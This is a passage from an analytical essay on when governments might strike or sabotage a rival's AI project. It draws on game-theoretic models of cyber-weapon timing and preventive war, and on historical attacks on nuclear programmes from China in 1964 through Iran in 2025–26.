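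Stealth has the opposite effect on timing. Axelrod and Iliev hold persistence at 0.8 and find that the best threshold falls from 3 to 2 when stealth reaches 0.5, and to 1 when it reaches 0.7. An attacker that expects to go undetected has less reason to wait for large gains. Better detection after an attack therefore makes attackers more patient, while faster repair of flaws that nobody has yet exploited makes them less patient. Most security programmes do some of both, so it is hard to predict which effect will dominate.

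A busy market in zero-day exploits also shortens the life of each one. The more people search for flaws, the more likely someone else is to find the same one and sell it to the target. Axelrod and Iliev expect holders to respond by using their exploits sooner. AI systems that find many flaws would have the same effect even if the target's own staff worked no faster.

The die understates how much stakes vary, because in international affairs a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker with a persistence of 0.95 waits for 16, and the one with 0.5 waits for 8. Faster patching still leads to an earlier attack, but both attackers are more patient than they were with the die. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn that defenders can infer little about their vulnerability from a quiet period. An AI company that has never suffered sabotage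 may already have an intruder in its network who is saving the access for the month before a breakthrough.

In all these examples, striking costs the attacker nothing except the weapon. Sabotage of a great power's AI project could also bring retaliation. If each use costs a fixed amount *c*, the rule becomes

$$s \ge c + wV(P-S)$$

with *V* now counting gains after that cost. In the die example with *c* at 3, the threshold falls from 5 to 4 when persistence drops from 0.95 to 0.5. However fast the target patches, the threshold can't fall below 3. Faster patching can hasten an attack that was going to be worthwhile anyway, but it cannot make a reckless attack attractive.

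### Stuxnet and other cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The worm used four zero-day exploits, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers hid it carefully, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high for the United States and Israel because delaying Iran's enrichment programme was worth much more before Iran could build a bomb than it would be afterwards. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour immediate use, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the attackers apparently used the worm as soon as they could. They add that the attackers may have given too little weight to what would happen if the code escaped, as it did. The escape exposed the sabotage and so weakened the norm against industrial sabotage by cyberattack.

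The attack on the energy company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, had little stealth. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. An attacker should save a weapon it can use only once for a serious occasion. Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran's leaders thought they had one, since they wanted to show audiences at home and abroad, soon after the exposure of Stuxnet, that they were not passive. Mistakes in the code suggest that the programmers were in a hurry.

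Chinese espionage fits the model less well, because China was using its access when the stakes were not especially high. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected the access to expire soon, or expected some victims not to notice for years. Either would explain the behaviour, but they give no direct evidence of what China expected. An analyst who is free to set the stakes, stealth and persistence after the fact could fit the model to almost any date of attack, so the cases illustrate the reasoning but do not test it.

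In their last case, they think a government struck too early. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near some disputed islands, China halted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China controlled 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China could not do the same again. China's hold over the market would probably have lasted many more years without the embargo. In the model's terms, persistence was high and stealth very low, so China should have saved the embargo for a more important dispute.

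A blockade of advanced chips would have similar properties. While a rival depends on imported chips, the threat to cut them off remains effective from year to year, but carrying it out would give the rival a strong reason to develop its own supply. If the rival is already building chip factories, persistence is lower, so the case for waiting is weaker.

### When the stakes rise and then collapse

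Axelrod and Iliev assume that the stakes vary randomly each year and don't depend on the previous year's, although they think such dependence would matter over very short intervals. The stakes are more predictable for an AI project, because stopping it is worth more as it approaches a breakthrough and little after the point of futility.

A two-year version of the model captures this. Suppose an attack is worth *s* now and will certainly be worth *s*′ next year, after which the project is beyond reach. Striking now is worth *s* + *wSs*′, and waiting is worth *wPs*′. The attacker strikes now if

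$$s \ge w(P-S)s'$$

If a strike next year would be worth 10, with *w* at 0.9 and *S* at 0.1, an attacker with a persistence of 0.95 strikes now only if doing so is worth at least 7.65. With a persistence of 0.5, the threshold falls to 3.6. An attacker that expects its weapon to keep working can therefore wait until shortly before a strike would become futile, while one that expects to lose its access will accept a less valuable strike.

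To use this rule, the attacker has to know what a strike would be worth. That depends on how close the rival is, which the attacker usually doesn't know.

### Waiting for evidence

Bas and Coe study a government in that position in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). One state, the builder, is trying to develop nuclear weapons. Another, the observer, watches imperfectly and must decide each year whether to attack or keep bargaining. The builder's programme has two stages. Each year the builder has a chance ε of completing the first stage or, once that is done, a chance λ of completing the second and acquiring the weapon. The observer has a chance σ each year of learning which stage the programme has reached.

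Bas and Coe focus on cases in which the observer would attack at once if it knew the programme was in its second stage, but would tolerate a programme in its first. If intelligence shows that the programme is still in the first stage, the observer's suspicion drops to zero and it waits. If no intelligence arrives for long enough, the observer may attack on suspicion alone. Some of these attacks are mistaken because the programme is still in its first stage.

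After *i* years without news, the observer's belief that the programme has reached the second stage is

$$b_i = \frac{N_i}{(1-\varepsilon)^i + N_i}, \qquad N_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{i-j}\,\varepsilon\,(1-\lambda)^j$$

Suppose the builder has a 20% chance each year of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second. After five years without a weapon, the observer puts the chance that the programme is in its second stage at 59%. After ten years it is 80%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. If the two chances are swapped, it reaches only 26% after five years and 36% after ten, and never exceeds 44%. The absence of a weapon is reassuring in this case because a programme that had entered a quick second stage would probably have produced one by now.

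That reassurance depends on Bas and Coe's assumption that everyone learns immediately when the builder succeeds, which suits bombs better than AI. A state could use a powerful AI system in secret, so the absence of an announcement would prove little. It is also unclear what would count as the second stage. The start of an intelligence recursion is a natural candidate, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack.

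A short second stage also makes it dangerous to wait for proof. If the observer attacks only after it has firm intelligence that the second stage has begun, the chance that the builder finishes first is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma-\lambda\sigma}$$

If a rival project has a 20% chance of completion and a 30% chance of detection each year, the chance that it is completed before it is detected is about 45%. With an 80% yearly chance of completion, this rises to 93%, and raising the chance of detection to 80% only lowers it to 83%. A government facing recursive self-improvement that lasted a few months would have to review its intelligence far more often than once a year, or attack before it had proof.

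Bas and Coe find that the observer attacks on suspicion alone sooner if the expected shift in power grows enough, or if the losses it would suffer by attacking fall enough. The builder then succeeds less often, but mistaken wars become more likely. Small changes make no difference, because the observer reconsiders only at intervals. Governments that expect superintelligence to shift power decisively, and that could sabotage a rival with little loss to themselves, are therefore especially likely to attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

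Bas and Coe conclude that policies meant to reduce proliferation by delaying programmes may instead encourage it. When the second stage becomes much harder to complete, the observer usually becomes more patient, and it may relax so much that the builder is more likely to succeed. For AI, this means a government should not count successful sabotage as pure gain if it then stops paying close attention to the rival project.

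Better monitoring also has mixed effects. Bas and Coe find that it generally makes mistaken attacks rarer, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming. But when monitoring is very poor, improving it may help the builder, because the observer more often learns that the programme is still in its first stage and calls off its attack, which gives the builder more time. Once monitoring is fairly good, further improvement generally makes the observer more likely to catch the second stage in time, so fewer programmes are completed and attacks become more common. Transparency about AI projects would prevent some mistaken strikes, but it would not necessarily reduce the total number of strikes.

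In this model, much of the change in states' behaviour over time comes from chance, both in when the programme progresses and in when the other state finds out. Coe (2012) explains this in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, a dissertation that contains an early version of the model written with Bas. A crisis can build, fade after reassuring news, and return some years later, even if the cost of war and the size of the threat stay the same.

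Bas and Coe also compared the model with history, and they report that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most encounters between builders and potential attackers. In one test, which covers 22 episodes, they counted a programme as close to success when the most likely date range in an American intelligence estimate began four years or less in the future. For many episodes they had to use American estimates instead of the potential attacker's own, and they had to judge whether some governments had seriously considered attacking. They report that their results hold without the more doubtful of these judgements. However, four years is a long time in AI, and an observer that treated every frontier project within four years of AGI as close to success might be on permanent alert.

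In a follow-up article, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal when a programme is rudimentary or when the observer believes it is nearly complete, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous to the builder, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it. A builder that expects such an offer will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. This suggests that the verifiable agreement MAIM's supporters hope for might come only when an attack is already close.

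### Better evidence against worse odds

In Bas and Coe's model, the observer gains information by waiting, and its only risk is that the builder will finish. Its attack is as likely to work in five years as it is today. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the attacker always knows what a strike would be worth but may lose the means to carry it out. A government considering sabotaging an AI project could learn more by waiting, but in the meantime the project might finish or the government might lose its means of attack.

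The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that stopping a real threat is worth 100 and that any strike costs 30, whether or not it works. The payoff from a strike is then

$$\text{payoff} = \text{belief that the threat is real} \times \text{chance of success} \times 100 - 30$$

| Date | Belief that the threat is real | Chance of success | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 0.9 | −3 |
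| Middle | 0.6 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.3 | −3 |

A strike is worthwhile only in the middle period. Before then, the evidence is too weak, and afterwards the target is too well protected. If the target hardens its project and cuts the chance of success in the middle period to 0.4, the payoff from striking then falls to −6, and a strike isn't worthwhile at any date.

The table shows the case where new evidence raises the government's estimate of the threat. At the early date the government can't count on this, because it has no reason to expect new evidence to raise its estimate on average. If it puts the threat at 0.3 today and will later settle on either 0.6 or zero, the two outcomes must be equally likely. Waiting is then worth half of 12, or 6, since the government can call off the strike if its estimate falls to zero. This is still better than striking early and losing 3.

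Now suppose the early belief is 0.35. An early strike is worth 1.5 and waiting is worth 7, so a government that expects no hardening waits. A government that expects the chance of success at the middle date to fall to 0.4 strikes early, because waiting would be worth nothing. Striking early is the better choice whenever the government expects that chance to fall below about 0.54. A government that strikes early has a 65% chance of hitting a project that posed no threat, compared with 40% if it had waited for the middle date and the evidence had pointed to a threat.

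Whether hardening hastens a strike or rules it out therefore depends on how frightened the rival already is when it sees the hardening coming. With these numbers, an early strike is worthwhile only if the rival puts the probability that the project is a threat above one third. A project can get through the dangerous period without provoking an attack if it hardens while its rivals think it harmless, but it may provoke one if it starts during a crisis. Starting the work could also be enough to raise the rival's estimate above one third, say from 0.3 to 0.35, if the rival takes it as a sign that the project is serious.

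A government is less willing to wait when sabotage has a smaller downside. If a strike subtracts 10 from its payoff instead of 30, then even at a belief of 0.3 an early strike is worth 17 and waiting is worth 16. The government attacks on weak evidence even though no one is hardening the targets. A strike that subtracts 50 is not worthwhile at any of the three dates. These results support the worry that covert cyberattacks would come early and often, and suggest that missiles would become attractive only if leaders valued stopping the project much more.

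For AI, the chance that a late strike succeeds might be lower than 0.3. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then prevent the attack altogether. On that view, the last good date to strike comes before the rival completes its system, and a government that waits for the clearest evidence may not get it until the rival has succeeded and can protect itself.

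### When both sides can strike

In the models discussed so far, only one state has a weapon. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a fuller treatment would let each side exploit the other's weaknesses. Two RAND papers model the race to AGI as a game between two countries, but only one of them allows for an attack. In the other, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country can choose only between a normal and an accelerated pace of development, so the results don't bear directly on strikes.

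Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, first models sabotage in a single round. The United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, which means that each country does better by sabotaging the other regardless of what the other does. A single round can't show when a country would strike, since there is no later date to wait for. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable.

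The die example can also show the effect of preemption. Suppose a government's access has a persistence of 0.95, and it sees a 40% chance that its rival will strike first and destroy that access. If its own attack would remove this danger, its effective persistence is only 0.57, and its threshold drops from 4 to 2. The rival may be making the same calculation, which would give both sides reason to strike sooner even though neither has repaired any flaws.

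Root does find a way towards cooperation when he adds risks that accumulate as development continues, such as misuse, misalignment or proliferation. Those risks could create the conditions for the two countries to support nonproliferation.

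## The historical record: strikes on nuclear programmes

Strikes on nuclear programmes are the nearest historical precedent for strikes on AI projects. In both cases a rival spends years building something that outsiders can partly see, and might be safe from attack once it succeeds. A government watching a half-built reactor has to guess how close the owner is to a bomb, how long its own aircraft could still destroy the reactor, and how much a strike would delay the programme. Governments have made such guesses since the Second World War, so their beliefs about when they would lose the chance to strike can be compared with what happened afterwards.

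The earliest target was a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, which the German nuclear project needed for its reactor. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the Allies' extensive campaign against it. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942. In November 1943 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs and set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The Allies could keep trying because they were already at war with Germany, whereas a government at peace has to decide whether one attack is worth starting a conflict.

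### China, 1963–64

The United States had to decide whether to strike China's nuclear programme while China was building its first bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable", and a senior arms-control official remembered him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. His administration's deadline was the first Chinese test, which American intelligence had estimated in late 1960 would most likely come in 1963.

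The military gave Kennedy little encouragement. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from propaganda to a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, the Chiefs called overt force unrealistic, partly because China might sign under pressure and then violate the treaty. They thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese retreat. Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow that July, but Khrushchev was not interested and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

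American officials then considered acting without the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs drew up a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Taiwan offered commandos, and Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied what a strike on China's nuclear programme would achieve. In his first study, in 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to American weapons than the United States was to Chinese ones. In his second, in April 1964, he estimated that an attack would gain "some time", perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defences, so a second attack would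 be harder. The United States might also not know where all the targets were. Johnson did see a benefit in delay, since it would remove India's immediate reason to build its own bomb.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test go ahead rather than launching an unprovoked attack alone, and he approved this the same day. They kept open the possibility of striking if the United States and China were already fighting, and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that he took a Chinese nuclear capability for granted. Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace, though Burr and Richelson doubt that anyone can say how much this mattered.

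The advisers badly misunderstood the programme. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they watched Baotou, where they thought they had found a reactor. China was instead using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson's April study described that plant as perhaps impossible to complete, although it had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January. In late August, a week after Chinese workers had assembled the first test device, the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year. On 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb, the agency's scientists predicted a test within six to eight months.

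Sabotage teams sent only to Baotou would have left Lanzhou running. By September, even destroying Lanzhou would not have removed the uranium China had already produced. When the president made his decision, it may already have been too late to prevent the first test, though nobody in Washington knew this.

The test did not end American interest in an attack. In November Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought China's nuclear sites worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. Navy officials expected China to have a missile submarine within a few years, and in 1965 they proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. China's first bomb still left it far from having an arsenal that could reach the United States, so the passing of Kennedy's deadline ended only one kind of opportunity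 to attack.

Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. Kennedy had feared that a bomb would make China more aggressive towards its neighbours, but it did not, and within a decade China was on better terms with the United States. The officials who opposed a strike understood what China would do with a bomb better than they understood when it would have one, which made the uncertain date much less important.

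### Iraq, 1981

Israel wanted to destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started operating. France was building the reactor near Baghdad, and Israel expected it to start up in the summer of 1981. Bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material from its fuel over the city, which the prime minister, Menachem Begin, thought no Israeli government would be willing to do. Begin also faced an election at the end of June, and feared that his opponents would not order the raid if they won. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June.

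Israel could still have hit the reactor in the autumn, but the harm to bystanders would have been much greater. That risk set the deadline, and Iraq's defences had little to do with it. A data centre could likewise become harder to attack without harming bystanders if hospitals or power grids came to depend on it, even if its owner did nothing to protect it.

Begin later told Israelis that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs". The reactor was under international inspection. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, reports that Iraq wanted to learn skills it could use later if it acquired a more suitable reactor outside inspection, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons in this one. If that is right, Iraq was not close to a bomb when Israel destroyed the reactor, though the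 reactor may have been a first step towards one.

Whether the raid worked is still disputed. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, credited it with making the Gulf War easier. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, so Iraq lost its main supplier as well as the reactor. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but it still brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon within ten years. Dan Reiter's 2004 policy brief, as summarised by the blog Duck of Minerva, concludes that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's programme and may even have hastened it.

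The claim that the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer depends on the assumption that Iraq would otherwise have held back for some years. That is plausible but hard to prove, since Iraq was at war with Iran and already wanted nuclear expertise. There is stronger evidence that the raid made the programme harder to detect and destroy. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that Israel knew nothing of Iraq's new efforts for most of the 1980s. Saddam had dispersed and hardened the facilities, and 43 days of bombing in the 1991 war failed to destroy the programme. United Nations inspectors eventually dismantled it on the ground.

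This resembles a danger in Bas and Coe's model, in which an observer that has delayed a programme relaxes and so gives it a better chance of success. Israel had struck before its deadline, but Iraq's next programme had no single reactor to bomb and no visible start-up date. That programme was interrupted because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the ensuing war, which no planner in 1981 could have counted on.

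### Syria, 2007

In 2007 the United States declined to bomb a Syrian reactor that Israel then attacked. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir, quoted by Fuhrmann, that the air force could have destroyed the target easily, but that bombing a country without warning or justification would cause "severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were confident that the building housed a reactor but much less confident that Syria had an accompanying weapons programme.

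Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it began operating. The physical deadline was the same as for Osirak, and both allies knew this. They differed in how much proof they needed before acting and in how much harm they would suffer if the reactor survived. Israel had fought several wars with Syria and was within reach of a Syrian attack.

The operation caused Israel almost no immediate trouble. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack. Syria did not rebuild the reactor. This is the best result in the record, although civil war broke out in Syria less than four years later and would have made any large nuclear project difficult.

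### Stuxnet and the zone of immunity

Iran enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that it could build itself, so it had no single reactor whose loss would cripple its programme. Most analysts attribute the Stuxnet computer worm to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm forced Iran to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010.

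Estimates inside the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Sceptics noted that Iran soon replaced the machines and that its output of enriched uranium recovered. Both the estimates and the sceptics could be partly right, because Iran might have expanded faster without the attack. Even on the higher estimate, the operation delayed Iran by less than Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China, but it did not cause a war. It also gave the American government an argument for asking Israel to wait.

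By early 2012 Israel was growing less willing to wait. Its defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity". Iran was moving some of its enrichment to Fordow, a site inside a mountain near Qom. Barak argued that once Fordow held enough centrifuges and uranium, an Israeli attack could no longer stop the programme, whether or not Iran had decided to build a weapon. In the earlier notation, he feared that *d*, the date at which defences defeat an attack, would come before *e*, the date at which the evidence would justify one.

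The United States had a later deadline for the same site because it had built a 30,000-pound bomb for deeply buried targets and had bombers large enough to carry it. American officials could therefore wait for clearer signs that Iran was making a weapon. If Israel waited too, it would lose its own ability to act and would have to trust a future American president to use the larger bomb.

Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence who flew in the Osirak raid, wrote an opinion piece on what he called Israel's last chance to strike Iran. He argued that Iraq and Syria never fully resumed their nuclear programmes after Israel attacked them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this claim misleading at best, because Iraq's leaders responded to the Osirak raid by agreeing that they needed a deterrent. A government that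 considered Osirak a lasting success would have expected much more from a last-minute strike on Iran than Braut-Hegghammer's findings support.

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that an attack was less likely than press coverage suggested, and unlikely to work. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Iran had spread its programme over several sites, might have undiscovered ones, and had enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly without foreign help.

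Israel did not attack in 2012. In September its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, set a new red line at the United Nations, based on how much medium-enriched uranium Iran held, and said that Iran might reach it by the following spring or summer. Iran kept its stock below that line by converting some of the uranium into a form less suitable for further enrichment. In November 2013 Iran accepted temporary limits on its programme, and under the 2015 nuclear agreement it stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad.

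Fordow may well have been beyond the reach of Israeli bombs by then, as Barak had warned. But he had assumed that the last good chance to stop the programme would disappear with Israel's military option, and for several years an agreement limited the programme more tightly than a strike was likely to have done. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the next year. From 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60%, close to the 90% usual in weapons.

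### Iran, 2025–26

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, more than thirteen years after Barak's warning. Some of the conditions that had made a strike unlikely in 2012 had changed. Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024, so they now had the history of open conflict that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found missing. Israeli aircraft had badly damaged Iran's air defences that October, which made an attack easier. Iran had meanwhile built up a much larger stock of highly enriched uranium, which brought it closer to being able to make a weapon.

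Fordow was still too deep for Israel's bombs. On 22 June American bombers hit it with the 30,000-pound bombs, and the United States also struck Natanz and Isfahan. Israel had let its own deadline for Fordow pass, and the United States did eventually act. Barak still had reason to doubt that it would, because Israel had to wait through three changes of president and had started the war itself.

President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. Reuters' *Sneak Bombings, Murdering Scientists Delay but Not Stop Nuke Development* (2025) reported that the strikes would test the widely held view that such attacks can delay a programme but not end a determined effort to build a bomb. In an early assessment, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months, but the Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International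 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

These estimates partly measured different things. Restarting a few hundred centrifuges is a much smaller task than rebuilding an industry, and making a usable weapon requires further work. The biggest uncertainty was what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. Bombs could bury that material or block access to it, but outsiders could not be sure whether Iran had moved some of it first.

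Until the attacks in June 2025, IAEA inspectors regularly measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and the inspectors left the country, no longer able to say where the stock was or what condition it was in. The attackers had damaged the programme but lost much of their best evidence about what remained, so the next decision about whether to strike would have to rely more on suspicion.

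Israel had also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists and claimed responsibility at once, which it had not done after earlier covert killings. Researchers at Georgia Tech have compiled a dataset of attempts to remove nuclear scientists, going back to the race to capture German physicists in the Second World War. They conclude that such attacks may delay a programme by depriving it of individual expertise but are unlikely to destroy it, and that they could make the targeted country want nuclear weapons more.

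In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, eight months after the first American strikes. Inspectors had still not regained access to the bombed enrichment sites. Before June 2025, Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, a think tank, had expected Iran to rebuild after any strike, perhaps in ordinary residential areas or industrial parks but more probably deep underground. He thought further attacks might be necessary in the following months and years.

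The second war began eight months after the strikes of June 2025, an interval between the lowest and highest American estimates of the delay they caused. Because the war had other causes besides the nuclear programme, its date cannot be used to determine how long that delay would have lasted. The war does show that the strikes had not made the attackers confident enough to leave Iran alone. A government that uses force to delay a programme has to take into account every attack it will need, including those on targets that the first attack drove underground.

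### How often states strike, and how much delay they gain

Where nuclear programmes are concerned, the answer to Lebow's question in *Windows of opportunity* (1984), whether states jump through them, has usually been no. Fuhrmann lists many governments that seriously considered an attack and held back:

- Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona site in 1967.
- The Soviet Union asked for American help in the 1970s to attack a South African plant.
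- India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and once called off an approved raid at the last minute.
- The United States was ready to risk war with North Korea in 1994, but reached an agreement that temporarily ended the crisis.

Letting a window of opportunity close has sometimes had serious consequences. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and Pakistan also became a nuclear power. Even so, an attack might have been worse in some cases. Fuhrmann thinks a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta could well have led to war between India and Pakistan.

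In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied these decisions more systematically. They collected every known case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and used the cases up to 2000 to find out which conditions make either more likely. A history of violent conflict between the two states had a strong effect, with an estimated coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006, a result unlikely to arise by chance. Other researchers later obtained the same figures from the original data and code. States were also more likely to become targets if they had highly authoritarian governments or if their foreign-policy interests differed from the potential attacker's.

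*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), an earlier version of the work, found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters states. This seems to conflict with the individual cases. Washington worried about Chinese retaliation, and an Indian official said that fear of condemnation had helped to stop the raid on Kahuta. The difference may be partly because the analysis covers serious consideration of attacks as well as attacks themselves. Fear of a rival's bomb makes leaders consider an attack, but the prospect of retaliation or condemnation can still persuade them to reject it once they look at the details.

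For the AI debate, this suggests that a frightened government will not dismiss an attack just because it would be dangerous. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and China is authoritarian, which are two of the features that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with attacks. But a Chinese attack on an American project would target a democracy, and Fuhrmann notes that no democracy without nuclear weapons has suffered a strike on its nuclear programme.

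Fuhrmann and Kreps examined the results of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Only two, on Osirak and al-Kibar, took place in peacetime. They found that these two caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The American bombing in 1991 had both problems.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the attacks which delayed a programme came well before the threat was imminent. At that stage the target depended on one or two sites and on foreign suppliers, but the attacker had the least evidence of a coming weapon and the weakest legal justification. In the terms used earlier, the most effective attacks came before *e*. Governments that waited for better evidence generally faced a larger, more dispersed programme.

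Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center suggests why a programme's stage matters so much. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process, from uranium to bomb material, can rebuild quickly and has influential scientists and officials who want it to. Between these extremes, she expects mixed results. An attack may also persuade undecided leaders that they need a weapon for protection. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there have been too few attacks to establish much more. Iraq does not fit it well, because its programme was at an early stage when Osirak was attacked, yet it responded with a more determined effort.

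### How far the precedent carries

Sixteen attacks are too few to separate the effect of timing from everything else that differed between them. Several hit the same country during the same war. Israel carried out both of the clear peacetime attacks, and it chose those targets partly because it could destroy each in a single raid. A state that could not destroy its target this way might never attack, and so would be missing from the sample.

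The list of opportunities that states passed up is probably incomplete as well. Historians learned how seriously Kennedy had considered attacking China's nuclear programme only when documents became public decades later, and other governments have released much less. If many states secretly considered an attack and rejected it, attacks are even rarer relative to opportunities than the known cases suggest.

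Most of the targets were also much weaker than their attackers, and almost none had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann found some exceptions. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not attack. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war but missed. Israel was already believed to have a nuclear arsenal by then. Neither case shows what would happen if one great power successfully attacked a project that another regarded as vital to its future. The United States and China could each retaliate on a larger scale than Iraq, Syria or Iran could.

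Nuclear programmes and AI projects differ most in what survives an attack. Enriched uranium exists in limited quantities, takes months or years to produce, and must be physically stored. Even so, a few hundred kilograms left inspectors and attackers uncertain about what Iran still had after the June 2025 strikes. Because the owner of an AI project can copy its model weights, a late strike on the project could achieve less than a late strike on a nuclear programme, unless the strike also removed the compute needed to run and improve the model.

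An early strike on an AI project, before there are final weights to copy, might compare better with strikes on nuclear programmes. But centrifuges and reactors are specialised equipment that few suppliers will sell to a suspected proliferator, whereas an AI company may be able to rent or redirect someone else's existing computers. The expected delay depends on how quickly the project could find such replacements.

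## Policy analysis: would a government know that its last chance had come

Kennedy's advisers misjudged when China would test a bomb, but they would all have recognized a test. A government watching a rival's AI project has no such event. It would have to judge from partial evidence whether the rival was about to become too strong and whether a strike next year would come too late.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out what would push a government towards that decision. RAND, where they work, published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They leave open whether AI will keep improving quickly, and ask how continued rapid improvement would affect international stability.

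### Four things that would push a leader towards attack

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the RAND version's list of variables in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The variables are the shift in power that leaders expect, how well the available ways of stopping it would work, how much a government would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

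Leaders feel more pressure to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and more still if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. The pressure falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces. Suppose one country reaches AGI a year before another, but both armies then need ten years to reorganise around it. The second country would finish eleven years after the first reached AGI, only a year behind, and can expect to make up that year.

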